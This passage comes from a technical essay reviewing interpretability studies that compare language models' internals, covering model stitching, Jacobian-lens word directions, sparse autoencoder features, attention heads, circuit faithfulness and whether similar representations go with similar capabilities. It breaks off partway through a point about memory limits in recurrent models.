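All of these tests used image classifiers. A language model predicts one of tens of thousands of tokens, so its late layers are less likely to collapse into a few clusters. The same problem could still arise on a multiple-choice benchmark with four answer letters, where two models might represent "the answer is B" in the same way but reach that answer for entirely different reasons. The artificial inputs are also harder to make for text, because words can't be adjusted gradually as pixels can.

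### What a working stitch implies

If a stitch works with a simple map and avoids these problems, $f$'s activations contain the information that $g$'s later layers need, in a form those layers can use after a change of coordinates. The third premise requires this. Stitching can show it and a probe can't, because stitching uses layers that another model already had.

A stitch can succeed even if the two models obtained the information in different ways. One model might add two numbers digit by digit, while another estimates the size of the sum and works out its last digit separately. If both represent the finished sum in a similar format at layer 20, a stitch at that layer can work perfectly. Researchers could also stitch at earlier layers to see whether the intermediate results match, but each stitch tests only what has been computed by that point.

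A low penalty does not imply equal ability either. The penalty is measured relative to $g$, so two models that are both bad at maths can have a penalty of zero on maths problems. When the models are stitched at an early layer, $f$ may contribute little beyond the identity of the words, leaving nearly all the computation to $g$. A strong $f$ stitched to a weak $g$ can do only as well as $g$'s later layers allow.

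### Stitching language models of different sizes

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, applied direct matching to three pairs of language models, each a smaller and a larger model from the same family. In each pair, they fixed a layer of the smaller model and joined it to the layer of the larger model that correlated most strongly with it under SVCCA. They trained two affine maps between these layers at once, one in each direction, and also trained the maps to undo each other.

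The usual measure here is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct next token, averaged over tokens. A lower loss means better prediction.

| Pair | Smaller model | Larger model | Small early layers, large later layers | Large early layers, small later layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
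| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues describe the stitched models as close to the originals. Their losses are close when compared with the loss from random guessing, which would be 10.8 for a model that guessed evenly among 50,000 tokens. The activations therefore carry over most of what the later layers need.

But the penalties are large compared with the differences in loss between the models. Gemma-2 9B's loss is only 0.16 lower than Gemma-2 2B's, yet giving it the smaller model's early layers raises its loss by 0.92, which cuts the geometric mean probability of the correct token by about 60%. Every stitched model had a higher loss than the smaller of the two models it combined. Only GPT-2 medium with GPT-2 small's early layers came close, with a loss of 3.08 against GPT-2 small's 3.07.

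Stronger early layers did not improve a weaker model here, although they did in Bansal and colleagues' image networks. This may be due to direct matching, which trains $T$ to imitate the weaker model's activations, so anything extra that the stronger model has computed counts as error.

Chen and colleagues also mapped activations into the other model's space and back before letting the original model continue. For the smaller models, this raised the loss by less than 1%. The small increase reflects the maps more than any similarity between the models, because a map into a space with more dimensions need not lose information, the training rewarded the maps for inverting each other, and the other model's layers never processed the activations.

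### Moving probes and steering vectors

The same maps can transfer a single direction from one model to another. To use a small model's probe on a large model, Chen and colleagues mapped the large model's activations into the small model's activation space and applied the probe there. They tested this on eight classification datasets, transferring probes from Pythia 70M to Pythia 160M. Probes trained only on the smaller model's full activations were about as accurate as probes trained directly on the larger model. Probes restricted to a few sparse autoencoder features also transferred on most datasets, but did badly at recognising programming languages and natural languages unless retrained.

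For steering, they used the two Gemma-2 models and tried to make them respond in another language. The steering vector was the difference between a model's average activation on text in that language and on English text. They then gave the model 163 prompts that did not ask for any particular language, and counted how many responses came back in the target language. Without steering, almost none did. These are results for seven of the 20 languages:

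| Language | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 79% | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 74% | 69% | 80% | 69% |
| French | 83% | 77% | 9% | 69% |
| Swedish | 69% | 48% | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 85% | 48% | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 42% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Hungarian | 72% | 6% | 2% | 1% |

German and Spanish transferred almost completely both ways, while Czech hardly transferred at all. Both models must have a usable direction for Czech, because each responded to its own vector. The failure probably comes from the map $T$, which Chen and colleagues trained on mostly English web text. They found that languages with more text in that collection transferred better. A failed transfer can therefore reflect the training data for $T$, even when the two models represent the property in compatible ways.

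The 9B model's own vector produced French only 9% of the time, but the 2B model's vector, applied to the 9B model, did so 69% of the time. Italian, Dutch and Portuguese show the same pattern. The 9B model can evidently be steered into French, so its own vector was a poor one. It would therefore be meaningless here to report transfer performance as a percentage of the performance of the 9B model's own vector.

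Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because they computed those vectors at the end of a chat prompt, near special tokens that do not occur in the text they used to train the maps.

In each of the three pairs, the two models have the same training data and tokenizer. Chen and colleagues suggest studying models from different families next.

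### The Jacobian lens

Comparing models from different families is harder because their tokenizers split text differently, so token positions don't line up. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, avoid this problem by comparing directions for individual words. They use 23 base language models from five families (Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo-2, Llama-3 and Gemma-3), with 160 million to 32 billion parameters. They include only words that are a single token in all five tokenizers.

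Murphy and Brostow find the direction for each word with the Jacobian lens, a method from earlier interpretability work. Adding a small vector $\delta$ to the activation at layer $\ell$ changes the final activations by roughly $J_\ell\,\delta$, where the Jacobian matrix $J_\ell$ contains the derivative of every final column with respect to every column at layer $\ell$. They sum the effects on the current and all later positions, and average over many passages of text.

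A language model scores each token $t$ by multiplying the final activation by that token's output embedding $u_t$ (apart from a rescaling that the lens holds fixed). The change in the score is then approximately

$$u_t^\top J_\ell\,\delta = v_t^\top \delta, \qquad \text{where } v_t = J_\ell^\top u_t$$

A small vector of a given length raises the score of $t$ the most when it points along $v_t$. For example, if the layers after $\ell$ only swapped two columns, a word with output embedding $(1, 0)$ would have the lens vector $(0, 1)$.

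Lens vectors describe how a model's later layers respond to a change in the activations, rather than how the model responds to an input, as ordinary activations do. This makes them directly relevant to the third premise, but because they are averages, they miss any effect that depends on the context.

Murphy and Brostow computed these vectors for 1,456 words and compared them across the 207 pairs of models from different families, using debiased CKA. The average CKA rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 near the end of the network. When they shuffled the words, the average was 0.002.

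Some of this agreement comes from the output embeddings, which are part of every lens vector. The embeddings alone give a CKA of 0.64. When Murphy and Brostow reset the layers to random values and kept the trained embeddings, the lens vectors still agreed at 0.57. The trained layers therefore add to the agreement, but by much less than the full 0.78. After they removed the part of each model's similarities predictable from its embeddings, the late layers still agreed at 0.54.

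Lens vectors agreed across models about as well as ordinary activations for the same words, which had a CKA of 0.76, or 0.88 with extreme values clipped. Agreement increased with model size up to about a billion parameters and then levelled off, which is some evidence against the idea that language models keep converging as they grow, at least for single words. Gemma-3 models agreed less with the others than expected for their size.

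### One rotation between model families

Murphy and Brostow next tested whether one model's lens vectors can steer another model. They used the Procrustes method to fit a rotation on 6,000 words for each of 56 pairs of source and receiving models from different families. They then took 300 other words that shared no stem with the first set, rotated each word's vector into the receiving model and added it to that model's activations.

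They judged the result by its side effects. Steering a model towards "dog" should also make "puppy" more likely, and much more so than "carburetor". For each vector, they recorded how the probabilities of 2,499 other words changed, and correlated these changes with those produced by the receiving model's own vector for the same word:

| Map between the models | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|
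| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Unrestricted linear map | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Unrestricted linear map, fitted to output embeddings only | 0.68 | 0.68 |

A rotation fitted to shuffled words produced no positive correlation. Murphy and Brostow summarise the first two rows as showing that a rotation recovers 92% of the steering effect of an unrestricted linear map. The 92% is a ratio of rank correlations (0.78/0.85 and 0.72/0.78 are both about 0.92), so it does not measure the strength of the effect. A transferred vector that changed every probability by a tenth as much as the model's own vector would still have a perfect correlation.

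Their experiments with other kinds of model show how much the strength of transferred vectors' effects can vary. They moved vectors from four language models into Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about images. In each test, they added the difference between two words' vectors to one half of a picture of two dogs. The model reported the new object in that half only in 92% of tests, compared with 100% when they used its own vector. Qwen3-VL had learned from paired images and text. In image classifiers that had never seen text, transferred vectors had 23% of the effect of the classifier's own vectors. For transfer in the opposite direction, the figure was 20%.

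In late layers, the rotation does only slightly better than a linear map between output embeddings (0.72 against 0.68). Its advantage is larger in the middle layers and largest in earlier ones, where the embedding map reaches only 0.44 to 0.48. Lens vectors are most useful in these earlier layers, before most of the model's processing has happened.

It is surprising that a rotation works, because two equivalent networks without nonlinearities could differ by any invertible linear map. Murphy and Brostow point out that transformers use normalisation, which rescales each activation vector to a standard length before a block uses it. Stretching the activations along some directions changes their lengths by different amounts for different inputs, and no fixed matrix in the next block can undo that. Rotations preserve length, so they are the only changes of coordinates, apart from uniform scaling,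 that such a matrix can undo (some versions of normalisation also allow a harmless shift). The angles between directions are therefore real properties of a model. Normalisation doesn't explain why two models should have the same angles, and Murphy and Brostow can only conjecture that the Platonic hypothesis does.

The angles are also far from identical. When Murphy and Brostow steered each model with its own vectors, the side effects correlated at only about 0.45 between models. A model can respond to a "dog" vector from another model much as it does to its own, yet differently from the model that supplied it. In terms of the third premise, the receiving model's later layers can use the direction, but its effects differ from those in the source model.

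The vectors also cover only part of what later layers use. Each vector corresponds to a word the model might output, but many intermediate results have no such word, such as the roles A and B that the symbol abstraction heads in Llama3-70B pass on. Two models could have closely matching vectors for "dog" and "puppy" and still represent roles incompatibly. To test whether roles are compatible, researchers would have to transfer the role direction itself from one model family to another and check whether the receiving model's answer switches from the ABA pattern to ABB.

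## What could count as the same skill in two models

A similarity score for a whole layer doesn't identify a skill. An RSA score of 0.5 could come from similar representations of topics, grammar or arithmetic, and a successful stitch between two models transfers all of these at once. The fourth premise requires a unit smaller than a layer and a rule for recognising that unit in another model.

Interpretability researchers have mostly used dictionary features, attention heads and circuits as their units of analysis. If researchers search the same model twice for any of these units and find different ones, a failed match between two models may show only that the search is unreliable.

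### Dictionary features

A single column of an activation rarely stands for one thing. It may be large for legal citations and also for closing brackets. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate such uses. It takes an activation $x$ from a finished model and computes

$$f = \sigma(Wx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = W'f$$

The vector $f$ has many more entries than $x$. Training pushes the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ towards $x$ while keeping most entries of $f$ at zero. Each entry is a feature, and its column in $W'$ is the direction the feature contributes to the activation. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it.

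Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of these networks on the same layer of the same model, with the same text in the same order. Only the random starting weights differed. Features have no fixed order, so the researchers matched them using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the rows of $W$ and once on the columns of $W'$. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7.

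In Pythia 160M, 42% of the 32,768 features were shared, compared with 30% of about 131,000 in Llama 3 8B. The threshold for counting features as shared is not especially strict, since a cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of one run's features appeared in none of the other eight.

Some of the unshared features are easy to interpret. One run had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the feature's description predicted well where it was active. The feature it was paired with in the other run responded to single characters inside longer words.

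The proportion of shared features depends on the training recipe. It was lower for larger dictionaries and higher after longer training. An older design, which penalises the total size of the feature values, was more stable than the newer one, which keeps a fixed number of features active. Earlier studies of GPT-2 with the older design and smaller dictionaries found that more than 90% of features were shared. The recipe therefore affects how to interpret a comparison between models. With the recipe that Paulo and Belrose used on Llama, even two models with identical internals would have matched on only about 30% of their features.

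### Matching features between models

Cosine similarity can't be used to compare features from different models, because the dimensions of their activations don't correspond. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) instead ran two models on the same text and paired each feature in one with the feature in the other whose activity correlated with it most strongly across tokens. This requires a shared tokenizer, so in nearly all their comparisons the two models belong to the same family, such as Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

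Lan and colleagues then removed pairs with no top token in common, cases where several features had the same partner, and features that responded most strongly to punctuation, spaces or padding. They typically kept about 20% of the pairs. They then tested whether the remaining features also had similar relations to one another in the two models. For each model, they built a matrix with one feature's direction per row, and they computed SVCCA and RSA on the two matrices. In the usual comparison, each row corresponds to an input.

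SVCCA between layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when the surviving features were paired at random. RSA was 0.195, compared with almost zero for random pairs. The features are therefore arranged far more similarly in the two models than chance would produce. But an RSA of 0.195 means that one model's ranking of the distances between features explains only about 4% of the variance in the other's. SVCCA is a looser measure because it ignores stretching along particular directions.

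Lan and colleagues also compared groups of features by theme. Between Pythia 70M and 160M, 24 pairs of "emotion" features had an SVCCA of 0.83, against 0.15 after shuffling. They assigned themes by keyword, though, and in both models "free" was among the most common keywords in the emotion group. Country features matched well in Pythia (0.72), but the match between the two Gemma models was not statistically significant.

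These results cover only the roughly one-fifth of pairs that passed the filters, so the other features may have no counterpart, or may have one that the method missed. As a control, Lan and colleagues trained two sparse autoencoders on Pythia 70M from different random starts and compared them layer by layer. The average SVCCA was 0.376, well below the best scores between different models. They attribute this to short training. Two autoencoders of the older design on a very small model reached 0.94. Researchers need such a control, made with the same recipe, to tell how much of the shortfall in a cross-model score comes from the models.

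### A shared space with different dictionaries

Lan and colleagues respond to the instability that Paulo and Belrose found by arguing that two dictionaries can describe the same space with different features. Suppose a model represents how formal a text is along one direction and how positive it is along another, at right angles to the first. One dictionary might have a feature for each direction. Another might combine the two equally, with one feature for formal praise and one for formal complaint. Both dictionaries can describe the same plane, yet every feature in one is 45 degrees from the nearest feature in the other.

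They therefore claim only what Chughtai and colleagues (2023) called weak universality, in which models learn similar functions but may implement them differently. Strong universality would require the models to have the same features and circuits.

The reply is reasonable, and it defends the second and third premises, which are about representations as a whole, better than it defends the fourth. If models share a space but not a set of axes, the space alone doesn't identify any one direction as a skill. Factor analysis of benchmark scores has the same rotation problem. Sparsity narrows the choice of axes, as varimax does for factors, but Paulo and Belrose's results show that it can leave much of that choice open. Someone who matches a factor to a feature may therefore be choosing the axes for both, and those choices could produce a good match.

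Researchers can avoid dictionaries by defining a direction through a contrast, as Li and Webb did with ABA and ABB prompts. The experiments with steering vectors showed that such directions can transfer between models. But the researcher chooses the contrast, so a successful transfer shows only that both models have a usable direction for that distinction, not that the distinction corresponds to a natural division of the models' abilities.

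### Attention heads

Everyone who studies Llama3.1-8B finds the same 1,024 attention heads, because the heads don't depend on a training run of the interpretability tool. Researchers still have to establish what each head does.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Mirrors*, tried to do this for eight functions, including retrieval, knowledge recall, mathematical calculation and inference. They had GPT-4o break 750 reasoning questions into steps and label each step with one function. After human annotators checked the results, 570 questions and 3,402 steps remained. For each of six models from the Llama, Qwen and Yi families, the researchers trained a probe to predict a step's function from the outputs of all the attention heads, then scored each head by how much it contributed to the prediction. They called the highest-scoring heads for each function its "cognitive heads". Llama3.1-8B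 had 59 for calculation and 139 for inference.

This evidence is correlational, but Ma and colleagues then masked the heads by scaling their outputs down to almost nothing, and counted how many answers stayed close to the original. Masking cognitive heads usually did much more damage than masking the same number of random heads. In one of the exceptions, masking the calculation heads in Llama3.2-3B left 80% of calculation answers close to the original, while masking random heads left 70%.

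For retrieval and recall, they also masked each function's heads while testing the other:

| Heads masked | Llama3.1-8B, retrieval | Llama3.1-8B, recall | Qwen3-8B, retrieval | Qwen3-8B, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 85% | 84% | 75% | 54% |
| Retrieval heads | 8% | 33% | 38% | 58% |
| Recall heads | 75% | 38% | 71% | 30% |

In Qwen3-8B, the retrieval heads and the recall heads each matter mainly for their own function. In Llama3.1-8B, masking the retrieval heads disrupted recall slightly more than masking the recall heads did (33% against 38%), although another measure of answer quality reversed that order. The retrieval heads in Llama may do something that both functions depend on.

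This is causal evidence about heads within each model. The claim that cognitive heads are universal is based instead on Ma and colleagues' observation that, in all six models, a small number of heads score highly for each function. But they don't pair any head in one model with a head in another, or test whether two models' calculation heads calculate in the same way. Very different mechanisms could also produce a small number of high-scoring heads. For example, Llama and Qwen could each have a few dozen heads that matter for arithmetic and use them for different steps.

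Feucht and colleagues' experiments on copying come closer to a cross-model test because they apply the same ablation to two models. The separation was clearer in one model than in the other. A successful comparison of this kind is informative because it could have failed.

Worse performance after ablating a head also doesn't establish that the head has a particular skill. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) found three heads in Llama-3.2-3B that were important for all six of the tasks it studied, from addition to science questions. One of them mostly attends to the marker at the start of the text, which gets 7.9 times as much attention as the rest of the prompt. A researcher who had tested only addition might have called it an addition head.

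### Circuits and overlap

A circuit is a larger unit than a head. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, explain how to test one. Take the prompt "The keys on the cabinet", after which a model should prefer "are" to "is", and a corrupted version, "The key on the cabinet". Run the model on the original prompt, but replace what travels along every connection outside the circuit with its value from the corrupted run. If the model still prefers "are" as strongly as before, the circuit is faithful. The score is

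$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m - b'}{b - b'}$$

where $m$ is the performance with the circuit alone intact, $b$ that of the whole model on the original prompts, and $b'$ that on the corrupted ones. A faithful circuit scores about 1.

Researchers often compare two circuits in one model by their overlap, which is the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. According to Li and Subramani, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that the circuits for two tasks in GPT-2 Medium shared 78% of their attention heads. One task is to identify who received an object in a sentence with two names, and the other is about the colours of objects. This is the kind of reuse that the definition of an internal skill requires, and it suggests that the model applies one algorithm to both tasks.

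Hanna and colleagues show why overlap alone doesn't justify that conclusion. They found circuits for several tasks in GPT-2 small and ran each circuit on the other tasks. The circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming a word's category (completing "diamonds, and other" with "gems") have a component overlap of 0.58. The category circuit has a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capitals circuit has a faithfulness of 0.2 on categories. The circuits for two variants of a number-comparison task have a similar overlap, 0.64, but each works well on the other variant.

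Across all pairs of tasks, circuit overlap and faithfulness correlate strongly (0.86), but much of that correlation comes from pairs whose circuits share almost nothing or almost everything. At moderate overlap, faithfulness depends on which components the circuits share. For instance, the connection from the input to the first feed-forward block is often crucial.

### Coarse and fine units

Li and Subramani tested whether shared components are specific to particular tasks, using six tasks and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they kept the 10% of components with the highest estimated importance. They defined the task's circuit as the components kept for at least half of the examples. They did this once with attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks as components, and once with the individual neurons inside the feed-forward blocks.

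They also ablated every task's circuit while testing every task. The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses without its own circuit, minus the average it loses without another task's circuit:

| | Heads and blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of one example's circuit that belongs to the task circuit (median) | 89% | 4% |
| Specificity gap (percentage points) | 0.7 | 29.4 |
| Overlap between circuits of different tasks | 0.56 on average | near zero for nearly every pair |
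| Overlap between two methods on the same task | 0.23 | 0.16 |

Circuits made of large components are consistent across examples, but removing another task's circuit harms performance on a task as much as removing its own. Circuits are specific to their tasks when they are made of neurons, but few neurons recur from one example to the next. Neuron overlap between tasks is low, and the main exception is between the easy and hard questions from the same science benchmark, which are treated as two tasks.

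Circuit overlap needs a chance baseline as much as CKA does, because coarse circuits can include so many of a model's components that some overlap is unavoidable. In Gemma-2-2B, a circuit has about 24 components, of which about 22 are feed-forward blocks, and the model has only 26 such blocks. Any two selections of 22 blocks from 26 share at least 18, so two such circuits must overlap by at least 18/30, or 0.6, even if they share no other components.

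The last row of the table shows a more serious problem for matching. Li and Subramani estimated importance with two standard methods, and the coarse circuits these produced for the same task in the same model had an overlap of only 0.23. Circuits for different tasks overlapped more than that when they were found with a single method, the one used for the rest of the table. If researchers found a circuit in Llama with one method and a circuit in Qwen with the other, a difference between the circuits would be weak evidence of a difference between the models.

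Dictionary features don't resolve the trade-off. Li and Subramani repeated the analysis in Gemma-2-2B with sparse autoencoder features and got results close to those for neurons. In the two-names task, for instance, removing all 256 features that recurred across examples left accuracy at 100%, whereas removing the most important features for each individual example made the right name far less probable. Apparently, the recurring features encode the sentence template, and the features that select the name change from sentence to sentence.

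Addition is the most promising case for a skill made of large components. Removing the components found only in the addition circuit cut accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, the components outside the shared core were not specific in this way. All of these tasks need only a short answer, and the pattern could differ in larger models.

### One task, several mechanisms

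A single faithful circuit may contain more than one mechanism. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed prompts from two tasks, addition and entity binding (identifying which object is in which box), and looked for a single circuit. In Llama-3.1-8B, the addition circuit had a faithfulness score of −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition, so the model seems to solve the two tasks differently. But the circuit from the mixed prompts scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, and nearly all its connections came from one or both of the separate circuits. Someone who mistook the mixture for a single task would not have discovered the mistake from the faithfulness score.

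The same thing could happen within an ordinary task. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks that changed the wording, the subject matter or the number of items, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. Across three models, they compared 136 pairs of variants. Each circuit worked on the other variant in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for retrieving the first object in a list scored 0.93 at that and 0.27 at retrieving the eighth.

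The count makes transfer look somewhat rarer than it is. Each pair allows two transfers, and 172 of the 272 succeeded, or 63%. Even a modest loss counted as a failure if it exceeded the estimated noise. About three quarters of the pairs also came from the box task. Still, the one-way cases matter for the fourth premise because "same" and "different" don't describe them well. One variant may need everything the other needs and more, or the two mechanisms may partly overlap.

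Overlap again gives little warning. Pairs that transferred both ways had a median overlap of 0.54, and pairs that transferred one way had 0.55.

### Tests for a claim of sameness

Between models, researchers can't even compute the overlap of two circuits directly, because head 10 in layer 5 of Llama has no designated counterpart in Qwen. They need a criterion based on what the units do. If the criterion is too loose, any two models that can add have "the same skill", with the whole network as the unit. If it is too strict, the copies of one model that differ only in their random start might fail. The evidence above suggests five tests that a claim of sameness should pass:

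1. The unit reappears in each model when researchers change the random seed, the discovery method and the sample of prompts. The match rate within a model then serves as the yardstick for the rate between models.
2. Removing the unit harms several tasks that should need the skill, and harms them more than it harms unrelated tasks. It also does more harm than removing a random set of the same size and type.
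3. The unit keeps working when the wording, position or subject matter changes. If it works only for the first item in a list, the claim should be about first items.
4. One procedure, fixed in advance, identifies the unit in both models. The same procedure has to reject pairs that ought not to match, such as an addition unit in one model and a translation unit in the other.
5. After a simple map between the models, the unit's output from one model has the predicted effect in the other, and this works in both directions. If it works in only one, the better description may be that one model's skill includes the other's.

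The last test is demanding, and failing it is not conclusive, since a badly trained map can also cause a failure. But it is the only one that checks whether each unit can replace the other. Units that passed only the first four could still belong to different mechanisms with similar effects. None of the studies above applies all five tests to one skill in two model families.

The symbol abstraction heads in Llama3-70B and in Li and Webb's small models would be a good place to start, since the later steps differ between these networks. If the heads passed, the models would share the step of identifying roles but not the skill of completing the pattern.

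## Whether similar representations go with similar capabilities

Finding the same skill in two models is difficult, so researchers might instead compare whole layers and expect models with similar representations to have similar factor scores. This works only if models with similar representations also have similar abilities.

Two models can be alike in ability because they answer the same share of questions correctly or, more strictly, because they get the same questions right and make the same mistakes on the rest, which is functional similarity. A score matrix records only the share of correct answers, so a factor analysis of it could not distinguish two models that answered opposite halves of a benchmark correctly.

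A direct test would take many pairs of language models, measure how similar each pair's representations are, and check whether the more similar pairs also have closer scores. Most of the studies below are less direct.

### Problems that most models fail

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) argue that models can share representations without sharing reasoning. They gave 14 instruction-tuned models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, 800 problems: 200 each from GSM8K, TruthfulQA, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene). They recorded each model's activations at the last token of the problem, before the model had written anything, and averaged CKA over all 91 pairs of models.

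If similar representations went with success, the models should be most alike on problems that most of them solve. Usama and Chang found the opposite. They called a problem hard if at most four of the 14 models solved it (201 problems) and easy if at least ten did (224 problems):

| Measure | Hard problems | Easy problems |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.897 | 0.830 |
| SVCCA | 0.847 | 0.793 |
| Neighbour overlap | 0.645 | 0.584 |
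| Linear CKA, GSM8K only | 0.76 | 0.89 |

Adding two models of about 70 billion parameters changed the gap in CKA only slightly, from 0.067 to 0.062. Only mathematics followed the expected pattern. Usama and Chang suggest that few methods solve an arithmetic problem, so successful models have to use similar ones, while there are many ways to reason about science or common sense. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result and say it needs independent testing.

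One proposed explanation for the general pattern is that models attend more diffusely to hard problems. Each attention head would then average over much of the text, which would reduce the differences between models. In six models, attention was more spread out on harder problems, with correlations of 0.41 to 0.48. But attention can also spread further over a longer text, so the same correlation could appear if the hard problems were just longer.

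The CKA values are hard to interpret because Usama and Chang used ordinary rather than debiased CKA. They subtracted the column means, but this does not remove the chance similarity that grows with a model's width. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) gives widths of 1,536 to 5,120 columns for open language models. Random activations that wide would have a CKA between 0.88 and 0.96 on 201 problems. The chance level for real activations is lower, but we can't tell how much lower without shuffling the inputs, so the 0.897 could be mostly agreement between models or mostly bias.

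The bias explains less of the gap between hard and easy problems. The hard group is slightly smaller, which raises its chance level by less than 0.03 if the activations are equally spread out in both groups. The gap is about the same size when measured by neighbour overlap, whose chance level doesn't depend on width.

The mixture of benchmarks is a more serious problem. Within single benchmarks, CKA was higher on hard problems than on easy ones by 0.110 for ARC, 0.084 for TruthfulQA and 0.007 for HellaSwag, but lower by 0.122 for GSM8K. These four gaps average only 0.02. Pooling the benchmarks can create a larger gap, because the hard and easy groups contain them in different proportions, and any two models will both represent a maths problem differently from a HellaSwag scene. The gaps for single benchmarks are also unreliable, because ordinary CKA is higher in small samples, which inflates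 the value for hard problems when a benchmark has few of them.

Even a well-measured gap would provide little evidence about the link between capability factors and model internals, because this comparison is between problems rather than models, and every model contributes to both groups. The models with the most similar representations might still have the most similar scores.

Usama and Chang address the question more directly by grouping each model pair's problems according to whether the two models gave the same answer. CKA was 0.906 where the answers agreed and 0.951 where they differed. It was highest, at 0.959, where both models were wrong. But these groups also vary in size, and the comparison still uses ordinary CKA.

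### Similarity before any training

Usama and Chang also ran the 800 problems through copies of the models with random weights. These untrained models were more alike than the trained ones, with a CKA of 0.864 against 0.612. Width can't fully explain this, since neighbour overlap was also higher (0.592 against 0.435).

An untrained transformer mixes the vectors of a prompt's tokens more or less at random, so two prompts that share many words will probably have similar activations in any such network. A high similarity score between trained models may therefore partly reflect the prompts' shared wording rather than the effects of training.

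Usama and Chang conclude that training makes models' representations less similar. The total similarity score does fall, but this could happen even as models come to represent meaning more similarly, if training replaces a crude layout based on wording with a richer one that models share only in part. Wu and Khosla's experiments provide some evidence for this, because scrambling a sentence's words lowered the agreement between trained models far more than paraphrasing it did. Shared vocabulary alone would have produced roughly the reverse.

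### Before and after the decision

Usama and Chang divided each model's layers at a "decision" point. CKA between models averaged 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it, and the drop exceeded 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs. They conclude that models encode a problem in similar ways but compute the answer differently. If so, findings about early layers should carry over from one model to another, but findings about reasoning in late layers mostly should not. That would make it harder to match a reasoning factor to model internals.

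The dividing point is the first layer at which a probe can predict, better than chance, whether the model will answer correctly. If the model does better on some benchmarks than on others, a probe could do this as soon as the activations indicate which benchmark a problem comes from, even if the model has not yet computed anything about the answer. The dividing point may therefore have little to do with a decision.

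The paper also reports an average CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274 for everything after the decision unless the two figures cover quite different layers. Murphy and Brostow used debiased CKA to compare the directions for individual words across model families, and found that agreement rose towards the end of the network. Their result counts against a general rule that late layers have nothing in common, but it doesn't contradict the drop, because word directions are different from activations.

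### A probe for correctness

Usama and Chang next tested whether different models' activations contain shared information about the models' own success. They trained a probe on one model's activations to predict whether that model would answer correctly. When they applied the probe to a second model's activations, its predictions of the second model's success were right 66% of the time.

The margin over always guessing the more common outcome ("correct" for a strong model and "wrong" for a weak one) is small, about 25 of the 800 problems. That guess would be right 62.9% of the time. Usama and Chang's methods section also doesn't explain how a probe fitted to activations of one width can apply to a model with a different width.

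To test whether the models use this information, the researchers deleted from the activations the direction that the probe relied on, then counted how many answers changed. Only 1.5% did, which they interpret to mean that models share information about correctness without using it to produce answers.

The 1.5% figure comes from only 70 answers, because all 14 models solved just five of the 800 problems, so it represents about one changed answer. Usama and Chang therefore repeated the test in eight models, using 60 to 100 easy problems per model that the model itself had solved. Between 3% and 7% of the answers changed, with an average of 5.5%.

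Even these better figures don't show that shared representations have no effect on the models' answers. A probe with two outcomes has only one set of weights, so the ablation removes little more than a single direction out of thousands. There is also no obvious reason a model would need a signal that predicts its own success, since a student can solve an equation without first recognizing that it is easy. A more relevant experiment would remove shared information about the problem, such as an intermediate result. Cruder interventions do change answers. Switching off one attention head changed up to 63% of the answers in the smallest Qwen model.

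### Similar representations, different memory

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that stitched language models together, compared pairs of models in *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*. The models came from three families trained on the same text with the same tokenizer, which rules out the most obvious reasons for a difference. The families differ in how they store earlier text. Pythia is a transformer, whose attention heads can look up any earlier token. Mamba and RWKV are recurrent, so they compress everything so far into a state of fixed size.

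Chen and colleagues hid 16 facts near the start of about 1,900 tokens of filler and asked the models for one of them. At around 2.8 billion parameters, Pythia answered correctly 34.5% of the time, Mamba 5% and RWKV never. In a larger rerun, Pythia scored 32 percentage points higher than Mamba. The order was the same in all ten comparisons at matched size.

The failures fit the difference in design. A 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba retrieved 6.5% of facts from early in the text and 32.6% of those near the end, possibly because its state lost earlier details. The largest Pythia retrieved about the same share from both places (44% and 45%).

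There is a simple limit behind this. If a state can hold $B$ bits and the text contains $N$ unrelated facts, the state can preserve on average at most

$$\frac{B}{N}$$

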